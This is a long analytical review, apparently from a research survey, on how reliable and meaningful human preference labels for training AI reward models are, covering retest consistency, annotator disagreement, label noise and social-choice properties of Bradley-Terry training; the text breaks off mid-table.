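In the larger retests, people chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. The descriptions included details such as the years of life a patient would gain and the time already spent waiting. Each session repeated six pairs among 60, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognize.

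In the larger of the two experiments, which had 82 participants, people gave their own most common answer at least 99% of the time, on average, on three pairs where nearly everyone favored the same patient. On three pairs that divided the group, the average was between 86% and 88%.

These percentages look higher than a retest rate would. Someone who gives the same answer 86% of the time will match on two randomly chosen occasions only about 76% of the time. But some people never changed their answers while others changed them often, and accounting for this raises the group's rate to roughly 80%, which implies an 11% error rate in the simple model.

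Misclicks explain little of the inconsistency. After each choice in this experiment, a window named the chosen patient and asked the participant to confirm. Participants went back to change their answer in fewer than 2% of the repeated trials. Inconsistent answers tended to be ones that participants found difficult and took longer to give.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. They varied the difficulty of the pairs, from the easiest, where seven of eight features favored one patient, to the hardest, where four favored each. Participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the features conflicted.

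Keswani and colleagues also found evidence that people's preferences change over time. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session, then checked how often models from different sessions agreed. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew. Independent slips can't explain this, because a slip is as likely after one day as after ten. Some participants had simplified their decisions by the end, considering fewer features, while others seemed to vary at random.

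When someone's answers change over time, we can't tell why from her choices alone, and better statistics can't solve this problem. Her later answers may deserve more weight if she thought harder about kidney allocation and changed her mind, but her earlier ones may deserve more if she has become bored and now looks only at the number of children.

The kidney studies are the best available evidence on whether a person's choices stay the same when a comparison is repeated, because each used pairwise choices, repeated them many times and controlled for position. But the patients were described in short lists of facts that a participant could take in within seconds, whereas two AI answers may run to several paragraphs.

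### Stable averages and unstable people

Averages over many annotators can be very stable even when individual annotators' answers are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects human preferences about advertisements in AI answers, randomly split its preference judgments into halves and estimated the preferences separately in each. The split-half reliability was 0.966 for unlabeled advertisements and 0.975 for labeled ones.

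This shows that the collective result is reproducible, but it provides almost no information about individual picks. Suppose the true win rates of different advertisements vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The correlation between the two halves would be about 0.04 with one pick per advertisement in each half, and 0.98 with 1,000. A developer who collects a single label for each pair is much closer to the first case.

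Descriptive judgments may be steadier than preferences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale and later rated 24 pairs again in reverse order. They repeated their exact rating of overall similarity for 16 pairs and of similarity in meaning for 19, and no rating moved by more than one point. This sample is also small, but it suggests that people can judge two AI answers in much the same way on separate occasions, at least when they are asked what the answers are like rather than which is better.

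### When the same annotator gives a different score

Ghafouri and colleagues make the broadest case against treating labels as preferences. They sort annotators' responses into four kinds, some more revealing than others. They say developers should discard non-attitudes, improve the questions that lead people to construct preferences, fix whatever causes measurement artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

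The evidence comes from numerical ratings, not pairwise choices. In PRISM, people scored AI models' answers during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI model from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

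They then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which the prompt, answer and AI model were identical but the scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Kind of response | What it reflects | Scores one annotator gave the same answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference about the matter | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" | 25 |
| Constructed preference | Whichever consideration stood out at the time | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
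| Measurement artifact | A failure of the procedure, such as not reading the answer | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political remark | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases in this table because the scores conflicted, and they acknowledge that the cases can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among labels. The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the table but less than 4% of the 683 pairs.

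The classification also relies on judgments about what people could plausibly care about. The researchers treated generic content, such as greetings, as a sign that a stable preference was unlikely, which helps explain why they classified all 18 conflicts over generic content as non-attitudes. The annotator who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have had no view of it, or she may have thought it was a perfectly good greeting and been unsure whether that deserved full marks or the middle of the scale.

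The headline rates have a more serious problem, because many of the pairs were not repetitions. Only 65 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts and identical answers. In most of the others, the same prompt had received different answers, and an annotator who scores two different answers differently isn't contradicting herself. A robustness check on a wider pool of 43,933 pairs of similar prompts found a rate of 54.9%, but those pairs were also matched by prompt, so many of them presumably had different answers too.

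PluriHarms used seven pairs of similar prompts, not repeated prompts, to produce its 673 observations. In four of those pairs, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and the other asked about pupils' personal details more broadly. In about 106 cases, annotators scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. The detailed analysis treats these responses as consistent, but they are also among the 240 counted as inconsistent because the gap is so large. Counting them as consistent would lower the inconsistency rate from 35.7% to about 20%.

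The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are better evidence. The two scores in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator scored the version about "boron control systems" 100 and the version about "boron levels" 0. Few people know what either request would do to a reactor, so annotators may have judged by the unfamiliar wording alone.

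An annotator's ratings can change from one day to the next without changing which poem she prefers. If she rates both poems 20 points higher on Tuesday than on Monday, she still favors the same one. Small changes in ratings can also reverse her preference. If she scores two poems 70 and 66 on Monday and 66 and 70 on Tuesday, each score has moved by only 4 points, but her favorite has changed.

### Are the consistent annotators harsher?

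Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the more consistent half of annotators in PluriHarms gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If this is right, averaging all annotators' scores makes an AI model more permissive than people with settled views would want.

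But "consistent" here means that a person gives similar scores to different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy. The researchers divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's scores, and counted a low ratio as consistency. Prompts on the same theme may really differ in how harmful they are, so someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones will look less consistent than someone who gives every prompt on the theme 100.

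The top of the scale could therefore produce the link with harshness by itself. Suppose two annotators agree about how much worse each prompt is than the next, but the strict one adds 40 points to every score. The lenient annotator gives three self-harm prompts 60, 75 and 90, and three other prompts 0, 10 and 20. The strict annotator gives the other prompts 40, 50 and 60, but gives all three self-harm prompts 100 because the scale stops there. The strict annotator's ratio is 0 and the lenient one's is about 0.16, although they are equally steady. Dividing by each person's overall variation doesn't remove the effect.

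In simulated panels of five, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the consistent half of the annotators could vote, and for 11 when only the inconsistent half could. These counts should be compared with the number for a random half, because prompts with scores near the cutoff of 50 will change verdict whenever the panel changes. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't know whether filtering would improve a reward model.

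In the same analysis, however, most annotators' scores varied less within a theme than in random sets of prompts, so their judgments had some structure.

### Replies to the critics

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness doesn't explain the conflicts, because conflicts persist among people who pass attention checks and the conflict rate depends on the wording and content of the prompt. The second point is stronger, since someone can pass a check and still skim the next answer. But annotators may also be less careful with some prompts, such as greetings, so dependence on content doesn't rule out carelessness either.

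Another objection is that better statistical models could account for the noise, for instance by estimating how reliable each annotator is. They reply that a model with extra noise parameters would still treat an answer with no preference behind it and an answer that depends on wording as differing only in degree, though the first should be excluded and the second needs a better question. This seems right, because a developer who knows that an annotator is unreliable on reactor prompts still doesn't know whether to replace the annotator or rewrite the prompts.

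They argue that averaging over many labels cancels out only random errors. They concede that nobody yet knows how common the problem is in practice or how much it affects trained models, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They also accept that human labels may matter less as training relies more on tasks whose answers can be checked, but they expect the labels to remain important in safety training, personalization and evaluation.

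They propose that 5% to 8% of each annotator's items be repeats. Repeating 5% would add about \$250 to a \$5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch some people who answer at random but not to rank the others. With 20 repeats, the margin of error for an annotator who truly agrees with herself 80% of the time is about 18 percentage points.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes basing annotators' pay partly on how often they repeat their own labels. That would give them a reason to concentrate, but also to adopt a rule that is easy to repeat, such as always picking the longer answer.

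### Defending an answer they had rejected

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when their choice is replaced. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. After some choices, participants saw the answer they had selected on a new page and were asked to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that labeled it as their selection.

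Participants failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had picked a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the other answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The swap came after participants had chosen. In ordinary annotation, the software has already stored the label by then, and nobody replaces it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that any label was wrong, or that people would have chosen differently if they had seen both answers again.

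Some participants may also have noticed a swap without objecting to it. Two AI raters coded the explanations and counted a swap as detected only if the participant said outright that the displayed answer was not the one they had selected. Criticizing the answer didn't count. Some explanations described the answer the person had picked, and nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have assumed that the website had made a mistake. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many of the choices were close.

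The experiment does show that written explanations are weak evidence of why someone picked an answer. Wu also cites earlier research in which people who were shown a face they hadn't chosen, and accepted it as their choice, were more likely to choose that face later. If the same holds for AI answers, asking annotators to justify their picks could change their later picks.

In a separate test of AI judges, Wu found that nine of 15 models almost always corrected a false statement about which answer they had chosen. However, some relied on seeing their earlier reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model, gave only its choice in its first reply, it accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%.

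### What reversed labels do to a reward model

To find out how much unreliable labels matter, Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF data after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers for a model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap took 32.6%. With 10% of labels reversed, accuracy on the original test labels fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would probably not notice the problem.

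The three-day retest's error rate of roughly 20% lies between those two thresholds. But the comparison is only approximate, because annotators had already mislabeled some of the HH-RLHF data before Wu reversed any labels.

Random labeling mistakes can nearly halve the measured gap between two responses without changing which one is ahead. If annotators would pick A over B 90% of the time, randomly reversing 16.3% of the labels lowers that rate to 77% and the Bradley-Terry gap from 2.2 to 1.2. With enough data, A would stay ahead at any reversal rate below 50%. Smaller gaps weaken the reward's influence in RLHF, but a developer can compensate by lowering the penalty for diverging from the starting model, provided the mistakes are spread evenly across prompts.

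Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. When half of the training labels had been reversed, the chosen answers scored no better than random ones. The corrupted model's own scores for its chosen answers still rose as the number of candidates grew, because the highest of 64 arbitrary numbers is usually higher than the highest of eight.

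### Ratings that contradict picks

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings of AI answers with pairwise picks. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk either scored single answers from 1 to 7 or picked the better of two, with "equal" as an option. The researchers combined three people's judgments for each result and converted the scores into preferences. The two methods gave the same result for only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

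| Result of the two methods | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same favorite | 27.3% |
| Both equal | 13.3% |
| One favorite, one equal | 45.0% |
| Opposite favorites | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement comes from ties. The two methods gave opposite preferences in 14.2% of pairs, and when neither gave a tie, their preferences matched about two thirds of the time.

The study also can't show that anyone contradicted themselves, because 13 workers did the ratings and a different 13 did the picks. To measure agreement among people who used the same method, Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth person's pick with the verdict of the other three and gave half credit when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%, and the same scoring gives 63.1% between the ratings and the picks. Much of the apparent conflict between methods may therefore be ordinary disagreement between people. The method probably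 still has some effect, because the 63.1% compares two verdicts that each combine three people's judgments, and these should agree more often than one such verdict and a single person's pick.

Bansal and colleagues then had annotators rate both answers side by side. When converted to preferences, these ratings still differed from the separate ratings for 58% of pairs. Seeing a second answer may therefore matter as much as whether annotators rate answers or pick the better one. But this comparison, like the previous one, also reflects differences between annotators and may include many ties.

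The evaluation method also affected which reward model looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on AI-generated picks and another on AI-generated ratings, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people evaluated the results by picking, the pick-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people evaluated by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. The pick-trained model's advantage disappeared, but the rating-trained model's lead of 0.7 points is too small to show a true reversal.

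A cleaner experiment would have the same annotators both pick and rate the same pairs, twice each. If their picks matched their ratings as often as they matched their own earlier picks, the choice between picking and rating would make little difference. Loomes and Pogrebna came close to this design in their gambling experiments and found large, predictable conflicts, but their participants gave prices rather than ratings. Nobody has yet shown conflicts of that size in one person's judgments of AI answers.

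### Clear differences and close calls

People's choices seem stable when one option is better in nearly every respect, and much less stable when each option has advantages. The kidney studies support this well, and the small retest of AI answers is consistent with it. Harm ratings of technical requests seem unstable when the wording changes, and so do scores for answers that people have little reason to care about.

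This pattern doesn't favor any one account of what the labels measure. If the Bradley-Terry model describes one person's repeated picks, an annotator should match her earlier pick 91% of the time when the two answers' scores differ by 3, about 61% when they differ by 1, and 50% when they tie. Constructed preferences and non-attitudes would also make annotators less consistent when the answers are close, so telling the accounts apart requires changing the wording or method.

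Pairs with close scores still matter for training. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward signal almost vanished, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This test exaggerates the harm from inconsistent annotators because it reversed every label in the close group, and they would at worst get about half of those wrong.

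Developers could drop the close calls, as the researchers did when they tested their memory-aware reward model. The remaining labels would be more reliable, but they would mostly compare good answers with bad ones. As a language model improves, more of the choices are between two good answers, and the reward model would have little evidence about those.

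## What the labels report when annotators disagree

Annotators whose own choices are consistent may still disagree with each other about the same answers. Developers usually train one reward model on everyone's labels, so each answer gets a single score even when annotators disagree about it. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers and found that those aiming for "high-quality" outputs rarely discussed whether people agree on what that means.

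### How often annotators agree

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two annotators give the same answer. Some of those matches happen by chance. Two people who toss coins to choose between two answers will match half the time. Coefficients such as Cohen's kappa correct for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

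Kappa is 0 when annotators agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they agree perfectly. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators agreed on 72.1% of picks, and kappa was 0.42.

Raw agreement rates from different tasks can't be compared directly, because chance agreement depends on how many options there are and how often annotators use each one. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) gives an extreme example from outside preference data. Three experts agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067 because nearly every item they judged was correct. The choice of coefficient also matters when one answer is rare. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators answered "yes" to one yes-or-no question only 11.8% of the time. For the same answers, kappa was 0.41 and Gwet's AC1 was 0.85, both of which correspond to raw agreement of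 about 88%.

No agreement coefficient corrects for how close the two answers are in quality. Two annotators will agree more often when one answer is good and the other is terrible than when both are good.

Three other recent sources report agreement on comparisons of AI answers. *AttuneBench* (2026) tests emotional intelligence in conversation, *TaP* (2025) generates preference data in several languages, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection that Nvidia uses in its training. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the figures for two older datasets. Weighted kappa, used in the table, counts a large difference in grade as worse than a small one.

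| Data | Task | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, 2026 | Picks | 72.1% | Fleiss's kappa 0.42 |
| *AttuneBench*, 2026 | Picks by three annotators | 57.6% on average | Cohen's kappa −0.02 to 0.23 |
| *TaP*, 2025 | Picks, with ties allowed | Nearly 80% | Not reported |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Six grades of preference, after filtering | Not reported | Weighted kappa 0.89 |
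| MultiPref, 2024 (older) | Graded picks, with ties allowed | Not reported | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2, 2024 (older) | Separate ratings, converted to preferences | Not reported | Weighted kappa 0.39 |

HelpSteer3-Preference is notable mainly for its filtering. Three to five annotators graded each pair of answers. The developers kept the three grades that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. If five annotators gave grades of 3, 2, 2, −1 and −3, the dataset would keep 3, 2 and 2 and drop the grades from the two annotators who preferred the other answer.

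This selection alone can produce high agreement. If five people chose at random among six equally spaced grades, keeping the three closest would give a weighted kappa of about 0.8. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that filtering contributes to their figure, along with strict recruitment and quality control. The 0.89 therefore measures agreement among the labels that remain, and is little evidence of how far the annotators agreed before filtering.

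### Error, values and readings

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has failed her driving test. One answer explains how to practice for the next attempt, and the other consoles her. Annotators who are asked which answer is more helpful could disagree for three reasons.

Annotators might disagree because one of them made an error, such as misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button. Two careful annotators might also disagree because they have different values, if one thinks a chatbot should attend to feelings first and the other thinks it should solve the problem. Or they might interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. These annotators might choose different answers even if they agree completely about which is more informative and which is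 more comforting.

The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random errors. If annotators have different values, developers need to personalize the model or find a fair way to decide between people. If annotators interpret the question differently, developers need to word it more clearly, because personalizing the model would mistake an ambiguous word for a difference in taste.

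Having annotators judge the same pairs twice helps to identify careless errors. If equally careful annotators had the same preferences and erred independently, they would agree with one another as often as each agreed with their own earlier choices. If they repeat 80% of their own choices but match each other on only 65% of the same pairs, random errors can't explain the gap. But retests can't distinguish different values from different interpretations of the instructions, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may be perfectly consistent.

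### Why annotators split over AI answers

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously been available only in combined form. They counted a pair as split if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's were split. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least two annotators strongly preferred opposite answers.

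The researchers then read samples of the split pairs and assigned causes, sometimes several to one pair. These were the most common ones shared by both datasets:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several reasonable interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors or broken output in an answer | 14% | 24% |
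| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Another user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server, while the other imitated its command prompt.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their examples make this plausible, but they inferred the causes from the texts. Answers often differ in length even when annotators agree, so the figures would be more persuasive with the same analysis of those pairs too. The categories also don't separate what annotators value from how they interpret "better". Someone who picks the short answer in the necklace example may like brevity, or may think "better" means "lets the user decide quickly".

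Annotators' explanations don't establish how much style affects their choices. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), only 5.9% of written justifications mentioned stylistic factors such as politeness, though that analysis counted length and complexity separately. Annotators also had instructions to focus on substance, which could affect what they write as well as what they pick.

The gap between a reward model's scores for two answers is a poor guide to whether annotators disagreed about them. Zhang and colleagues trained several 8-billion-parameter reward models and tested whether the gap was smaller when annotators were split. A model whose score gaps were unrelated to disagreement would get 0.5 on their measure. The Bradley-Terry models got between 0.44 and 0.49, even when they were trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on combined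 ratings scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed and 1.22 points apart when they didn't.

A better-trained Bradley-Terry model could learn to give evenly split pairs equal scores, but it would also give equal scores to two answers that everyone considers equally good. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model that predicts an average and a spread for each answer. It picked the preferred answer about as accurately as the ordinary models. In predicting which pairs would divide people, it reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, which is an improvement but still a weak guide to individual pairs.

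The same study also tested an AI judge, which picked a winner for 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which human annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed.

### Does the question mean the same to everyone?

Psychologists have developed ways to check whether a question works alike in different groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives Meredith's 1993 definition of measurement invariance, which can be written as

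$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi).$$

Here $X$ is a person's response, $\xi$ is the level of the attribute the test is supposed to measure, $g$ is the person's group, and $F$ is the distribution of responses. The equation requires people with the same level of the attribute to have the same distribution of responses, whichever group they belong to. Groups can still have different average responses if they differ in the attribute. A weaker version, metric invariance, requires only that a change in the attribute affect responses equally in each group, so one group may still give higher answers at every level of the attribute.

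Differential item functioning is a failure of invariance on a particular question. Suppose an arithmetic test includes a problem about batting averages. Among students who do equally well on the rest of the test, 80% of those who know baseball solve it, compared with 60% of those who don't. Solving the problem then depends partly on knowing baseball, so comparing the groups' scores on it would be misleading.

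For preference labels, each pair of answers could serve as a question, and the attribute could be how much an annotator favors information over comfort. Researchers could estimate this leaning from the annotator's other choices, then look for pairs on which annotators from two groups choose differently despite having the same leaning.

If one group of annotators always reads "helpful" as "informative", that reading affects every choice they make, so it will look like a stronger preference for information. To tell the difference, researchers would need some clearer questions, such as "Which answer contains more practical advice?" If the groups agree on those questions and also agree once "helpful" is defined, the original disagreement was probably about the word. If they still disagree about which answer they would want a chatbot to give, different values are the better explanation.

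Ghafouri and colleagues note that such tests require information about the annotators and several questions aimed at the same attribute. They argue for using the tests on preference labels, but no one seems to have done so directly yet. The nearest examples concern hate speech. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies Rasch's measurement theory to the evaluation of language models, cites a hate-speech corpus built with that theory and a study of how annotators' identities affect their judgments of hate speech. Judging hate speech is a different task from choosing between two AI answers. In *AttuneBench*, the two annotators who differed most in age, sex and mental health history agreed least, but three annotators are far too few to reveal a difference between groups.

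There is better evidence of what happens when annotators use different criteria. HH-RLHF annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained models that give each answer a range of possible scores, then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers and how much from unrecorded influences. The answers accounted for 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the combined data.

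The same method might reveal annotators who interpret an instruction differently, but it wouldn't identify the cause, since different tastes also widen the range of scores. Mixing criteria can also be dangerous. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time when trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% of the time when trained on both sets of labels.

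### One score for a divided population

Even if annotators make no mistakes and all understand the question in the same way, a model fitted to their combined labels can give the highest score to an answer that most of them like less than another. Suppose 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C, but if annotators compare all three pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry model gives B the highest score. With A's score set to 0, B gets 0.53 and C gets −0.99.

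| Pair | People who prefer the first answer | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

To see why B comes first, write $p_{ij}$ for the share of people who prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$. The best-fitting scores satisfy

$$\sum_{j\ne i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_{j\ne i}p_{ij}$$

for every answer $i$. In words, the model must predict the right total of wins for each answer, though it can get individual pairs wrong. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so the scores must put the answers in order of their actual totals. A's total is 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, B's is 0.45 + 1 = 1.45, and C's is 0.45.

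Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count. In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate earns one point on each ballot for every rival ranked below it. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that linear reward functions cannot always reproduce the Borda count.

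The reversal does not require unusual preferences. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which three of five people like blue best, but red wins the Borda count because the other two rank blue last.

B is a defensible winner in the example above. Nobody ranks it last, while 45% of people rank A last. B's average position is 1.55, compared with 1.9 for A. But B's victory depends on C, which everyone ranks below B. Without C, A would beat B by 55% to 45%. A would also come first if annotators compared it with both rivals but never compared B with C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that adding similar options can change the winner of a Borda count in this way. It also suggests that the rule's tendency to favor broadly acceptable options may help explain why some models seem like a "safe average".

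People can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters pretended to rank C above B, B's total would fall to 0.90 and A would win with 1.10. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) consider this less pressing for language models because each annotator sees only a few of an enormous number of possible answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count is also equivalent to replacing each person's utility for an answer with its percentile among all the answers, then averaging over people. This gives everyone equal influence but reduces the weight of strong preferences. In their example, a chatbot advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, while a minority badly needs the information. The Borda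 count favors leaving the grants out, even though mentioning them would bring more benefit on average.

If people's departures from an answer's average utility have the same distribution for every answer and are independent across answers, Bradley-Terry training normally ranks the answers by average utility. Disagreement then works like the noise in Thurstone's model. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't always determine this ranking, as is also true of one person's picks.

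### Majorities when one person labels each pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works as well as it does if it can fail to select the majority's favorite. They answer that developers usually pay only one person to label each pair. They assume that every possible pair of answers to a prompt gets a label from exactly one annotator, who may differ from pair to pair.

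Every recorded win rate is then 0 or 100%. An answer that beats all its rivals has the most wins, so the Borda count and the Bradley-Terry model both put it first, even if the labels among its rivals form a cycle. If all the labels fit a single ranking, training recovers that ranking.

The theorem is correct, but only one person labels each pair, so that person counts as the "majority". Suppose a developer draws a different person at random from the 55%/45% population for each of the three pairs. A wins both of its comparisons only 30% of the time, and B wins both of its own 45% of the time. In the remaining 25%, the labels form a cycle and all three answers tie. Training would follow the recorded labels every time, but it usually wouldn't rank the population's favorite first.

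The assumption is also hard to meet in practice. Datasets with only two answers per prompt can satisfy it, but they have no ranking of more than two answers to recover. MultiPref and HelpSteer3-Preference both use several annotators per pair. When a prompt has many answers, labeling every pair is expensive.

A reward model also pools labels that the dataset keeps separate. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) analyze models that convert each answer into a list of features and then score the features. Answers with the same features must get the same score, and the model learns from the average of their labels. Picks by different people can therefore produce an effective win rate of 55% even if each pair has only one label. More detailed features separate more answers but can also expose more conflicts that no single score can fit.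 In their experiments, an intermediate level of detail often gave the best fit.

Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's respect for majorities "largely incidental", because it results from saving money on labels. They propose that developers who collect several labels per pair take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winner. With enough annotators, this puts A first in the example. This procedure matches the Copeland rule, a voting method that ranks candidates by how many rivals they beat.

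When 55% of people prefer A to B, a majority of three annotators will favor A only 57% of the time, and it would take roughly 270 annotators to raise that to 95%. Majority labels also treat this 55% preference the same as a unanimous preference for B over C, so the gaps between the resulting scores can't show how divided people were.

### A preference or the result of a vote?

The Bradley-Terry scores in the example rank the answers B, A, C. Nobody in the population has that ranking. The scores therefore can't be a measurement of any person's preferences, even though every label was accurate. They result from a rule for combining preferences, and other rules give different results for the same people:

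| Rule | Result for the 55% and 45% groups |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry training on evenly sampled pairs | B comes first |
| Majority vote on each pair | A comes first |
| Nash learning | The model always writes A |
| Writing each answer as often as people rank it first | A 55% of the time, B 45% |

Xiao and colleagues favor something like the last rule when preferences differ between groups, because a model that always writes the majority's choice gives no weight to anyone else's preferences.

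A score can still accurately describe a population even if it describes no individual in it, just as households can average 2.5 members. B wins 72.5% of its comparisons when it meets A and C equally often. That figure describes only B's record against those two rivals, and it is a reason to prefer B only if there is a reason to count preferences this way.

Coyne's authority model could supply such a reason, but most annotators don't represent the public. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that when an unrepresentative group of contractors supplies the labels, training optimizes an unstated method of combining their preferences, not the preferences of society. Dai and Fleisig distinguish two tasks of a reward model, combining people's preferences and extending the result to new answers. Researchers have focused almost entirely on the second, and a model can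 predict new labels well even if no one has justified how it resolves disagreements.

A model can match a population's overall preferences and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size. In one, 80% of people prefer option A, and in the other, 20% do. A model that predicted 20% for the first group and 80% for the second would match the overall rate of 50% but be wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

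## What the labels respond to, and whether it is what was wanted

Labels can be consistent, repeatable and widely shared and still track the wrong thing, as they would if annotators always picked the longer answer.

Psychologists check whether a measure agrees with independent measures of the same attribute (convergent validity) and whether it is unaffected by attributes it shouldn't reflect (discriminant validity). If preference labels measure the accuracy of medical answers, annotators' choices should usually match the judgments of doctors who check each claim, and adding bold headings to an answer shouldn't make annotators choose it more often.

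In *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) suggested correlating ratings of AI-written summaries with word counts, to see whether annotators reward length, and comparing annotators with hand-picked experts. The experts need checking too, because in two earlier summarization projects that the paper cites, researchers agreed with one another in only 60% of cases in one and 73% in the other. Expert comparison works best where facts can settle a disagreement.

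### Features that predict the winner

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets for features that predict which answer wins, without deciding in advance what to look for. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then described each difference using about four features from a list of 32. The researchers had an AI model name the features from examples, then estimated how much each feature changed the win rate after allowing for the difference in word count.

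| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
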